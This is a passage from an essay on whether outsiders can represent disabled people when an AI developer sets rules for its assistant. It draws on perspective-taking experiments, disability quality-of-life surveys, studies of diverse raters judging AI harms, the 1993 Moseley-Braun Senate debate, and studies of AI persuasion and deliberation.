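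Goodin's proposal that we deliberate by imagining absent people works only if we imagine them correctly. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether trying to imagine another person's point of view helps people judge what that person thinks or feels. They described some of the tests to 336 people beforehand, and about two thirds expected it to help.

In 15 of the experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion on a face or deciding whether a smile was fake. In nine others, they predicted the tastes or opinions of another person, often a friend or romantic partner. In each experiment, one group was told to imagine the other person's perspective, while a control group did the same task without that instruction.

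Across all 25 experiments, the instruction to imagine the other person's point of view made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). Few of the individual experiments showed a clear loss, so it is safer to conclude that imagining does not help than that it does harm. Participants did try, and in some tests they relied less on their own point of view, but that improves a prediction only if they replace their own view with something more accurate. In an older study that Eyal and colleagues cite, married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming that their spouses agreed with them about everything.

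The control groups also had to think about the other person to do the task, so these results do not show that people can judge others just as well without thinking about them. Eyal and colleagues allow that taking a citizen's perspective might remind a politician of things she already knows about citizens, but they doubt that it would make her beliefs about them more accurate. The same would apply to an engineer who pictures the woman on the ward.

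The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly, using 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy, and some first wrote about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others had five minutes to ask their partner about all the statements or half of them. The table gives the average number of exactly correct predictions and the number that predictors thought they had got right.

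| What the predictor did first | Correct (out of 20) | Thought correct |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about three statements right. People who asked about every statement did much better than the control group, while those who asked about half improved only on that half. The statements were deliberately unrelated, so on real topics, a person's answer to one question may be a better guide to their other answers. Still, a doctor who has asked many patients about pain should not assume he knows what they think about work.

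Predictors thought they had got about twice as many predictions right as they had, and those who had asked were hardly more confident than those who had only imagined. In the experiment, confidence was not significantly related to accuracy. A developer therefore cannot find out whether the doctor understands disabled people by asking him how sure he is.

Epley and Eyal's later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, likewise recommends asking people directly as the most widely effective method. But asking works only if people know what they think and answer honestly, and Mansbridge's point about mistrust also applies. In field experiments in Maryland that Demos describes, Black residents were twice as willing to communicate with Black state legislators as with white ones.

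### How outsiders rate life with a disability

For the disability rule, the most important thing to predict is how good life is after a severe injury. In 1994 Gerhart and colleagues published a survey of emergency medical staff about spinal cord injury. Of the staff, 18 per cent imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe injury, compared with 92 per cent of people who had one. While 17 per cent of staff expected their quality of life would be average or better, 86 per cent of the injured people reported that theirs was. The staff knew these injuries from treating them in the first hours and presumably sympathised with their patients, but they rarely saw how those patients lived afterwards.

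Health economists measure such gaps on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, the public gave life on kidney dialysis a value of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56.

According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, people with first-hand experience of impaired health usually place a higher value on it than the public does, and the difference is much larger when they rate their own health. Mental health may be an exception, since some evidence suggests that people who have had mental health problems rate them as worse than the public does. An outsider who has learned that people adapt to illness could therefore underestimate how bad depression is.

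The gap between patients and the public may disappear when both rate the same written description of a hypothetical condition. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis that found almost identical values in that case. Patients even gave lower values than the public with time trade-off, a method that asks how many years of life someone would give up to be in full health. But *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* notes that a newer, larger meta-analysis did find differences between the two groups.

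Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap:

- **Adaptation.** People learn new skills, change their goals and get used to their condition, and outsiders do not allow for this.
- **Focusing.** Outsiders think about what the injury takes away and forget the friendships, jokes and television programmes that stay the same.
- **Scale differences.** Someone who has been very ill may use "8 out of 10" for a life that she would once have called a 6.
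- **Measurement.** Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most of the reported differences come from the methods used to measure health.

The last two explanations would make outsiders less mistaken than they seem, because the numbers would differ more than the lives do. But they probably cannot explain everything. It is hard to see how a different use of the scale could turn 18 per cent into 92 per cent on a question about being glad to be alive. And if patients agree with the public about a written description but rate their own health more highly, they may be considering things the description leaves out, such as their work and the people around them, which an outsider who has read only the description does not know about.

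Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tested two of the explanations against each other in a 2005 paper. Asking some non-disabled people to think about parts of life that a disability would not affect did not raise their ratings of life with paraplegia, but asking others to think about how their own feelings had changed after a difficult event did. It seems that outsiders underestimate adaptation and that a simple reminder can reduce the error. This is encouraging for virtual representation, because a doctor can learn about adaptation from a book.

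### Have disabled people lowered their expectations?

When disabled people rate their own quality of life highly, that may not show that their lives go well. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review of arguments about whose ratings to use, includes the objection that patients overestimate their quality of life because they have adapted or are in denial. It quotes the philosopher Jonathan Wolff on a happy slave, who "has real interests that are undermined by slavery" even if he prefers it to freedom. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences, which form when people come to want only what they can get.

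The objection is right that satisfaction can hide a loss, but this isn't true of every kind of adaptation. Suppose one woman stops climbing mountains after an injury and comes to love wheelchair basketball. Another stops looking for work because no employer nearby has a ramp, and after some years no longer minds. Both might rate their lives 8 out of 10. The first has found something else worth doing, but a job would still be in the second woman's interest, and her rating does not show this. A researcher could learn more by asking both women what they would change, and whether they would feel the same if suitable jobs existed.

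The objection also does not show that outsiders' ratings are better. Someone who has never been disabled can only predict what living with a disability would be like, and *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that healthy people may lack the information or imagination to judge severe conditions. The article also notes that patients may have a reason to understate their quality of life if low ratings bring more treatment. Many disabled people who say their lives are good also campaign for accessible buildings and better support, so they have not resigned themselves to whatever they are given.

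These findings suggest that an assistant talking to the woman on the ward should not open with a list of losses and leave her to infer the rest. It can accurately tell her that most people who have lived with a severe spinal injury report better lives than hospital staff expect, and that reaching this point usually takes time. It should not promise that she will be one of them. Some people never recover their spirits, which averages don't show, and surveys miss those who died or did not reply. Developers also should not treat high quality-of-life ratings as a reason to leave out practical help with money, housing and work.

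The doctor could reach the same conclusions by reading the surveys, but somebody first had to ask disabled people.

### What members do when they hold office

Someone may also know what a group needs and do nothing about it. Studies of politicians help show whether members of a group act differently from outsiders once they have power, but they are less useful for explaining why.

Since the mid-1990s, India has reserved a third of village council leaderships for women. Officials choose the villages at random, so researchers can compare reserved and unreserved councils without worrying that the villages with women leaders were more progressive to begin with. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan and found that leaders invested more in infrastructure that met the needs of their own sex. According to a summary by the research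 centre J-PAL, women leaders provided 2.62 more drinking water facilities on average but made fewer road improvements, and road conditions worsened by 8 per cent.

These figures are for Rajasthan. In an earlier version of the paper, based on 165 councils, Chattopadhyay and Duflo found that women leaders invested more in water, fuel and roads, while men invested more in education. Rural women in different places evidently want different things. An outsider who had studied women's needs in one state might have recommended the wrong projects in another.

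The randomisation identifies the effect of reserving the leadership for a woman, but it does not by itself show that the leader's gender caused the difference. Women leaders might also be poorer or less experienced than men, or have less hope of re-election. The researchers looked for signs that these factors explained the results and found none.

The study also does not show that men misunderstood what women wanted. The men may have known that women walked a long way for water but preferred to spend the money on something else. J-PAL's Spanish summary reports that women leaders were no more responsive to women's complaints than to men's. They served women better because their own priorities were closer to those of other women.

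A woman who heads a council can spend money on her own priorities, so an AI company should not expect six advisers without that power to have a similar effect. The study would have been a fairer test of virtual representation if it had included men who had asked women what they needed and promised to provide it.

*Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated to Advance Blacks' Interests* (Broockman, 2013), which Mansbridge cites, gives better evidence about motivation. Broockman emailed 6,928 American state legislators under a name that suggested a Black sender, asking for help signing up for unemployment benefits. He randomly varied whether the sender claimed to live in the legislator's district or far away, where the sender could not vote for the legislator.

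Legislators who were not Black were much less likely to reply when the sender lived far away, while Black legislators typically still replied although they had little to gain. Because the sender's address was varied at random, the experiment measures how much an electoral incentive affects each group's replies. Broockman could not randomize the legislators' race, so Black and other legislators may differ in other ways, such as party or the kind of district they represent. Every email came from an apparently Black sender, so the main comparison does not show whether Black legislators would have been as helpful to a white stranger.

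Lack of knowledge was hardly an issue here, since any legislator's office could work out how to help with a benefits claim. The result suggests that outsiders need a reason to act as well as an understanding of the group. The doctor may know exactly what the assistant should say but not insist on it if the company objects and no patient will find out.

### Who notices harm in what an AI system produces

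Developers use human ratings to decide which answers are harmful, and they can check those ratings for disagreement between groups. For years they typically used only three to five raters for each item and treated the majority's answer as correct. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, instead had 104 Americans of varied ages, genders and ethnicities rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

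The raters' majority verdict differed from that of the company's safety experts in 34 per cent of the conversations. The experts judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe in 30 per cent of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. Experts may notice dangers that ordinary users miss, at least when the danger is a matter of written policy. Aroyo and colleagues also found a great deal of disagreement overall, and that some demographic characteristics mattered more than others.

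For a later dataset, described in *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 images that an AI system had generated from people's prompts. The largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and white raters. When raters were asked how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. When they were asked how harmful others would find the image, the figures fell to 0.53 and 0.52. Perhaps people can partly allow for reactions they do not share, but the question did not specify which others, so nobody can check whether the raters were right.

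These differences are modest, and raters disagreed within groups at least as much as between them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the raters' overall agreement was 0.24. Young Black raters were the most cohesive group, agreeing with each other about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. If their agreement with others was close to the overall figure, their agreement with each other was still only about 0.33. East Asian raters as a whole agreed among themselves no more than with outsiders, and the same was true of Latino raters.

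Research on culture makes the same point. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) models 7,014 harm ratings by 1,279 people. A measure of the raters' cultural background, the type of conversation and the raters' familiarity with language models together explained 2 per cent of the variation. Adding differences between individual raters and between AI models raised this to 42 per cent, and nearly all of the increase came from the raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, finds that group identity matters more in socially sensitive tasks, such as judging toxicity, than in tasks such as comparing the meanings of words. It warns against predicting an individual's rating from their group.

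Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. One of them gave higher scores than the strictest expert in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower scores in 15 per cent. If ties count as half, the probability that this expert gave the higher score was nearly 0.69. The corresponding figure for Black and white raters in the image study was 0.57. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and there were only three experts. Still, a developer who asks one doctor about the disability rule may learn as much about that doctor's personal standards as about medicine.

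A group's members can notice harms that outsiders miss, even when average differences between groups are small. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels of five drawn from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 images as biased or hateful that the comparison panels considered safe. This is only about 6 per cent of the 450 images in that category, but those are the images a company would release by mistake. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters thought harmful, though they did better on violent and sexual ones. The researchers did not record the trained raters' backgrounds, so the cause could be their training or their lack of relevant experience. They also deliberately chose images that people disagreed about, which makes disagreement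 look more common than it would be in everyday use.

Fewer such studies cover disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), non-disabled people gave ableist comments (comments that demean disabled people) an average score of 6.19 for ableism, compared with 2.25 for other comments. Outsiders can recognise a good deal of ableism when asked to look for it, but it is harder to know what they would notice without being asked.

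### When to rely on an outsider

Outsiders seem most reliable when a need is concrete, widely shared and publicly known. Anybody can learn that wheelchair users need step-free entrances, and a doctor may know more than most patients about the risk of pressure sores. Experts can also spot breaches of a written safety policy better than ordinary users can.

Outsiders are less reliable judges of how a disabled person's life feels after years of living it, which of several needs should come first, and whether an apparently polite sentence is insulting. A disabled person's judgment is not fully reliable either, because members of a group disagree so much that one of them is a poor guide to the rest.

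The developer could test how well its advisers understand the people they speak for. It could ask the doctor, the philosopher and the panel member to predict how several hundred people with spinal injuries would answer 20 questions about the assistant, then ask those people the same questions. If the doctor predicted the answers as well as the panel member did, the developer would have some reason to trust him on similar questions. If both did badly, it should rely on the survey instead.

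## Whether an argument loses force without its advocate

Suppose the rehabilitation doctor takes that test and predicts disabled people's answers as well as the panel member does. The developer's staff might still ignore his advice and act on hers, even if both give the same reasons.

If this happens often, a group can lose out even when an outsider knows its interests perfectly. The panel member's advice would be more persuasive than the doctor's, but no better justified.

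### The argument in steps

Different writers have supplied parts of the argument for this view. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An affected group has a good reason for or against a proposed rule.
2. A reason influences the rule only as far as it moves the people who decide.
3. The reason moves them less when an outsider gives it, however skilled, than when a member of the group does.
4. When a member gives the reason, it moves them no more than it deserves to.
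5. Therefore, if only outsiders speak for the group, the reason will influence the rule less than it should.

The third premise draws on Mansbridge and Phillips. Mansbridge holds that belonging to an affected group gives a legislator "a certain moral force" in arguing for the group or asking for votes, particularly on issues that many colleagues have not thought through. She credits the point to Barney Frank, an openly gay member of Congress. Phillips adds that people tend to argue more vigorously for their own concerns than for other people's.

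The argument needs its fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. If a member's speech moved the staff more than her reason warranted, an outsider's less moving version might bring them closer to the right decision.

On this argument, a reason supports a rule equally well whoever gives it. A bolder claim is that the reason is weaker when someone outside the affected group gives it. Whether that is true depends on what a member of the group contributes.

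### What a member might add

The panel member can say that a particular sentence humiliated her, while the doctor can only report that a patient told him so. His listeners then have to trust both the patient's honesty and his memory. If they consider each 90 per cent reliable, and the two can fail independently, the chance that neither has failed is only 81 per cent. The member's version has more justificatory force here because her word is part of the evidence. But the doctor can make up much of the difference by playing a recording of the patient. He can also report what 300 patients told him, which is better evidence about patients in general than one person's experience.

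A stake in the outcome may suggest sincerity. A disabled woman who describes a humiliating conversation to strangers gives up some privacy, so they may conclude that she means what she says. But they also know that her stake gives her a motive to exaggerate. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave students a statement by a convicted criminal. He persuaded them when he argued for tougher law enforcement, against his own interest, but not when he argued for the opposite. When a change would cost the company money, the doctor may therefore sound more credible than the person who would benefit.

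A member who is present can also answer questions and reject a compromise. If the staff propose softer wording for the list of losses, the doctor may accept it because he gives up nothing. The panel member can say that the softer version is just as bad. If the staff need her agreement, she can block the wording as well as argue against it.

How persistently someone presses an argument also matters. Mansbridge quotes the political scientist Pamela Conover, who wrote that the sympathy we feel for other groups is "never quite the same" as the sympathy they feel for themselves. The doctor might raise a point once, while the panel member raises it at four meetings. But some outsiders persist because it is their job, as lawyers do for their clients.

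Lastly, it is probably harder to dismiss someone to her face. Young's point that having to answer others changes what people are willing to say applies here too. But the staff may just listen politely to the panel member without changing anything.

Of these contributions, only testimony clearly affects how well an argument supports its conclusion. The others affect how much attention the argument gets or the consequences of ignoring it.

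### Carol Moseley-Braun and the Confederate flag

A 1993 US Senate debate is a good test of the argument because senators voted twice on the same question in one day. The question concerned the United Daughters of the Confederacy, an association for women descended from people who served the slaveholding South in the Civil War. Since 1898 it had held a design patent on an insignia that included a Confederate flag. Design patents normally expired after 14 years, but Congress kept renewing this one. In 1977 the Senate did so without objection, according to that year's Congressional Record.

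Carol Moseley-Braun, an Illinois Democrat, became the first Black woman in the Senate in January 1993 and joined its Judiciary Committee. When the committee considered the next renewal that May, she objected, and the committee rejected it by 12 votes to 3 (Roanoke Times, *Senator Wins Fight Against Insignia*, 1993).

On 22 July, Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina tried to pass the renewal by attaching it to a national service bill. Moseley-Braun was at a hearing on a Supreme Court nominee when someone passed her a note about it, and she hurried to the floor. The Congressional Record (1993) contains the debate that followed.

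Her first speech was restrained. She argued that the amendment had nothing to do with the bill and that fewer than ten organisations had received such a patent that century. She produced a letter from the Patent Office showing that trademark and copyright law offered other protection. She said the association could keep using its insignia and doing its charitable work but should not ask the Senate to honour the symbol. She also mentioned that the ancestors of some Americans had been "human chattel" under the Confederate flag.

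Moseley-Braun then moved to table the amendment, which would have killed it. The motion failed by 48 votes to 52.

She took the floor again and told the Senate that the vote was about race. She said that, as the Senate's only African American member, she often had to make herself discuss the subject in "very intellectual, nonemotional terms". She read from an 1861 speech in which the Confederacy's vice-president said that the new government rested on the inequality of Black and white people. She promised to stand there "until this room freezes over" to stop the amendment.

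Several senators then urged their colleagues to reconsider. The Senate reversed itself that day and killed the amendment by 75 votes to 25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Bars Confederate Daughters’ Flag Use*. All 100 senators had voted the first time, so at least 27 changed sides.

### Noticing, finding the words, or being the speaker

Mansbridge treats the case mainly as an example of a representative noticing a problem. She points out that Moseley-Braun had almost certainly never mentioned the patent in her campaign and had no reason to fear that voters would punish her for ignoring it. The earlier renewals also suggest that even sympathetic colleagues had missed the problem. Helms pointed out that Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio, who now spoke against the patent, had voted for it three times.

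Inattention also explains some of the first vote. Moseley-Braun said that only three people were on the floor when the amendment came up, and that she had to catch others as they walked in to vote. James Exon of Nebraska, who had voted with her, thought that most of the 52 had no idea of the background. The journalists William Saletan and Ben Jacobs, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Another Myth Shattered*, use the same fact to argue that she deserves less credit for the reversal, because she mostly had to make senators look at what they had voted for.

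But some of the 52 had already considered the issue. Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican, had heard her in committee and voted with her there. He then voted the other way on the floor because he thought it unfair to target an organisation that, as far as he knew, had never shown any racism.

Finding the right words may have mattered more for people like him. Mansbridge suggests in a note that Moseley-Braun's experience as an African American helped her describe the issue in terms that changed other senators' minds. Her first speech contained most of her reasons, including slavery and the power of symbols. Her second focused on slavery, supported the argument with a historical document and made her anger clear. But the document was public, and any senator could have read it out.

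Some evidence also suggests that it mattered who was speaking. Howell Heflin of Alabama told the Senate that he revered his family and that his great-grandfather had signed the state's ordinance of secession. He nevertheless said he would support reconsidering the vote, and mentioned that Moseley-Braun was descended from people who had suffered under slavery. He had also told his legislative director, whose great-great-grandfather had been a slave, that his own ancestors would turn over in their graves if he voted with Moseley-Braun. The director answered that his would too. Two members of the affected group may therefore have influenced Heflin, one in a famous speech and the other in private.

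The *Record* also prints, before the first vote, a statement by Patty Murray, a white senator from Washington, who called the amendment "racism, pure and simple". Her charge did not win the vote, but the Senate reversed itself after Moseley-Braun made a similar one. The different outcomes may not be due to who made the argument, since Murray's statement was far shorter and it is unclear how many senators heard it.

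Besides persuading her colleagues, Moseley-Braun could hold the floor and delay a bill that her party wanted. Exon asked whether she would stop if her colleagues could assure her of the votes to reverse the result. Bill Bradley of New Jersey warned that those who had expected a "free vote", one that nobody would hold against them, would find that the public knew about it. Both senators were talking partly about the consequences of ignoring her, and a white senator who made the same threat could have brought about many of those consequences.

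The two votes therefore do not show whether the argument needed a Black advocate, because Moseley-Braun was the main speaker before both. Her presence was not enough to win the first vote, and nobody knows what would have happened if Bradley had given her second speech. The case is better evidence that a member may notice what others overlook, and that it helps if she has the power to make them listen.

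An adviser to an AI company cannot delay a decision by holding the floor, as a senator can. She could give a speech about the disability rule as good as Moseley-Braun's, and the staff could still publish the rule that evening. To give her similar power, the developer would have to let her delay a rule until she received a written answer to her objection.

### Should it matter who gives a reason?

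The third premise is about how people do respond to arguments, not how they should. A defender of virtual representation can correctly reply that staff who ignore the doctor's good argument are reasoning badly, but this doesn't refute the premise.

The reply does affect what the developer should do. If the fault lies with the staff, the developer could circulate arguments to them in writing, without names, and require an answer to each one. The panel member would then not have to describe the worst weeks of her life to make staff take in a point they had already heard from the doctor.

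This would work well for an argument from published statistics. For testimony, as on an anonymous panel, someone would also have to confirm privately that the writer is disabled.

### When hearers believe the advocate less

Testimonial injustice, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), could make the third premise false. It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of Fricker's examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury disbelieves a Black defendant despite strong evidence that he is innocent. Similarly, a product manager who expects disabled people to be bitter may hear the panel member's objection as bitterness and the doctor's identical objection as expertise.

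In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that people do not enter a discussion as equals, and that some are more likely to be heard whatever they say. She drew partly on research about American juries, in which men tended to talk more than women and jurors tended to choose white men with more education to lead them. Sanders recommended giving testimony a larger place, so that people could state their own perspective without having to present it as a common concern. But if listeners discount a person's arguments, they may discount her testimony as well.

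Some experiments hold the words constant and vary whether the speaker seems to belong to the affected group. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017), the political scientist Kevin Munger found white men on Twitter who had used a racist slur against other users. He used accounts he controlled to send them all the same reply, asking them to remember that such language hurts real people. Each account appeared to belong to either a Black man or a white man and had either many followers or few.

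Only the rebuke from a white man with many followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur. Munger estimated that the roughly 50 men who received it used the slur 186 fewer times over the following month. The same words had no clear effect when they came from a Black man, who belonged to the group the slur insults, or from a white man with few followers, so the men seem to have responded to status as well as race.

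In Rasinski and Czopp's *The Effect of Target Status on Witnesses' Reactions to Confrontations of Bias* (2010), white participants watched a person object to someone's racially biased remarks. They considered a Black objector less persuasive and ruder than a white one.

These studies suggest that an argument can be more persuasive when it comes from an outsider than from a member of the affected group. However, both studies concerned rebukes, and people may be especially quick to find a reason to ignore someone who accuses them or people like them. Staff who have invited a disabled woman to advise them are presumably more willing to listen. Neither study concerned disability or a group considering a rule.

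If the staff did listen better to the doctor, sending him alone might produce a better rule. But on Fricker's account, the staff would still be wronging the panel member by refusing to treat her as someone who knows things. The arrangement would also fail as soon as the staff asked a question that the doctor had not discussed with disabled people. The developer could instead have the two present the advice together and make clear that part of it came from her.

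### Stories and the people who tell them

Other experiments compare kinds of argument instead of kinds of speaker. Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) report 15 studies in *Personal Experiences Bridge Moral and Political Divides Better than Facts*. Participants respected opponents more when the opponents supported their views with personal experience, particularly of harm, than when they used facts. The researchers found the same pattern in face-to-face conversations about guns, in comments on YouTube videos about abortion and in 137 interview transcripts from Fox News and CNN. In moral disagreements, people also doubted personal experiences less than they doubted facts. Most people surveyed, however, expected facts to win an opponent's respect.

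This supports part of the case for testimony. But Kubin and colleagues mainly measured respect, and a person can respect an opponent without being persuaded. They also compared a story with a fact, whereas the doctor and the panel member might tell the same story.

*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, conversations that used only arguments about immigration had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged stories with voters without judging them, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. This effect is small and, if attitudes follow a bell curve, would move an average voter past about 3 per cent of the others.

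The canvassers did not have to be immigrants, and many of the stories were about someone they knew. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), bears more directly on who should speak. Fifty-six canvassers talked to 501 voters in Miami, and both transgender and other canvassers reduced prejudice for at least three months. With so few canvassers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups' effects. But it shows that an outsider who asks good questions and listens can change how people see a group.

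For the disability rule, these results support giving the staff stories as well as statistics. They do not show whether the staff need to hear the stories from the people who lived them.

### Persuasion by AI systems

A language model cannot have a spinal cord injury and has no stake in the rule. If an argument had its full force only when made by a member of the affected group, we might expect a model to be unpersuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again.

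The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, and how much further the models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
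| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned after using a coaching tool that showed them the reply the model would have generated at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive, and they still trailed the models by 4.1 points.

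The models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The human persuaders in this study reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This seems to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's results, but these persuaders chose their own approach and were typing to strangers about policies, not talking on a doorstep about a group of people.

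In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the model increased it by 21.3 pence. Neither the canvassers nor the model belonged to the group the charity helps, so in this report's terms both were virtual representatives of children in need. On this task, the model did much better than experienced fundraisers, although it had no experience of the children's situation.

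In a follow-up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters less when a developer has to decide on a rule within a few weeks.

The experiments weaken the claim that an argument has little rhetorical force unless a member of the affected group makes it, at least in text between strangers. They do not show that membership adds nothing, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare persuaders who belonged to an affected group with persuaders who did not, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person. The set-up also removed most of what a member might add, since participants could not see their partner's face and persuaders could not block anything. The researchers acknowledge that the models' advantage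 over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested models that were asked to discuss a subject rather than to persuade. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models about 65 policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. Random samples of Americans had already discussed the same proposals in deliberative polls, where participants receive balanced information, talk in small groups and question experts. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after a conversation with a model as it had in the polls. The travel conversations produced no such pattern.

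This gives some support to Goodin's view that people can do much of their deliberating without others in the room. But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the polls, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and did not shrink after conversations with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' responses may have matched what people wanted to hear, although they did not test this. People may also find it harder to dismiss a view when someone who holds it is present, but the polls differed from the conversations in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the result.

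Neither AI study holds an argument fixed and varies whether the speaker belongs to the affected group. Munger's experiment and Rasinski and Czopp's do, but they test rebukes. A study closer to the disability rule would give product staff the same written advice, tell half that it came from a doctor and half that it came from a woman with a spinal injury, and compare how the two halves redrafted the rule. In a second version, the staff could also question the adviser in person. If the woman's advice had more influence than the doctor's only in the second version, her answers would probably explain the difference better than her identity.

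### Moving speakers and bad cases

The fourth premise is that a member's argument does not move people more than it should. Critics of Moseley-Braun thought hers did. Helms warned against theatrics, and an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1993) compared her victory to a new orthodoxy on college campuses that would suppress offensive parts of history. That comparison seems unfair, since the vote banned nothing and the association kept its insignia. But the general worry is reasonable, because the anger and eloquence that can move 27 senators towards a good decision can also move them towards a bad one.

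A single vivid case can also move people more than statistics about many. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one hungry girl, Rokia, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. A short description of Rokia was enough without her being there, so an outsider can produce this effect as easily as a member of the affected group.

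Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were about equally associated with changes of mind. A confident panel member, or the doctor, might therefore convince the staff as easily when mistaken about a medical fact as when right.

The disability rule is an example. Suppose the staff hear the panel member's remark that she was glad nobody told her the statistics. She is sincere, she answers every question, and two people in the room are close to tears. The staff decide that the assistant should avoid statistics with anyone recently injured. Other patients may have badly wanted the numbers and resented having to search for them.

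The staff made this mistake, not the panel member. The developer could guard against it by having staff hear testimony in one meeting and settle the wording in another. Between the two, someone could write down the reason for the proposed change and ask a larger number of injured people whether it applies to them. The panel member should attend the second meeting too, because the answers may surprise her as much as the staff, and she may see how to write a rule that suits both kinds of patient.

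## Human panels and public input on AI values

The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that runs the US kidney allocation system, began rewriting its algorithm in 2003 and held hearings where patients could speak. Robinson describes the patients' objections and what happened to the proposals they criticised.

The old rules wasted organs because a young donor's kidney could go to an older patient with a low life expectancy, while a young patient could receive an old kidney and later need another transplant. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), which reports a talk by Robinson, describes two attempts to fix this. The 2008 proposal aimed to maximise the years of life gained, but would have disadvantaged older patients. A later one would have given the youngest fifth of kidneys to the youngest fifth of patients, and the rest to patients within 15 years of the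 donor's age.

Patients told officials that dialysis three times a week was miserable and that doctors had misinformed them. When asked whether quality or quantity of life mattered more, one woman said that patients wanted both.

A patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness that gradually destroys the kidneys, argued that a rule favouring the young would penalise patients who look after themselves. Healthy habits can delay kidney failure, so these patients need a transplant at an older age. A doctor could have worked that out, but it comes more easily to someone who has spent years trying to preserve her own kidneys.

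The federal government argued that the later proposal violated the Age Discrimination Act, and UNOS dropped it. The system introduced in late 2014 gave more weight to waiting time, though age still affects who gets priority for the kidneys expected to last longest. Robinson thinks that public input supported the government's argument and made agreement easier, but that legal and political authorities limited what the process could decide. Nobody knows whether UNOS would have dropped the proposal in response to patients alone.

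The public debate also largely overlooked the boundaries between the territories within which organs were shared, although waiting times could be 20 times longer in one territory than in another. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over these boundaries. A lung from just across the state line would have gone to a New Jersey resident, even one who was less ill. By suing, Holman could ask a court to make the authorities respond, which a patient at a hearing could not do. UNOS later replaced the fixed boundaries with a radius around each donor hospital.

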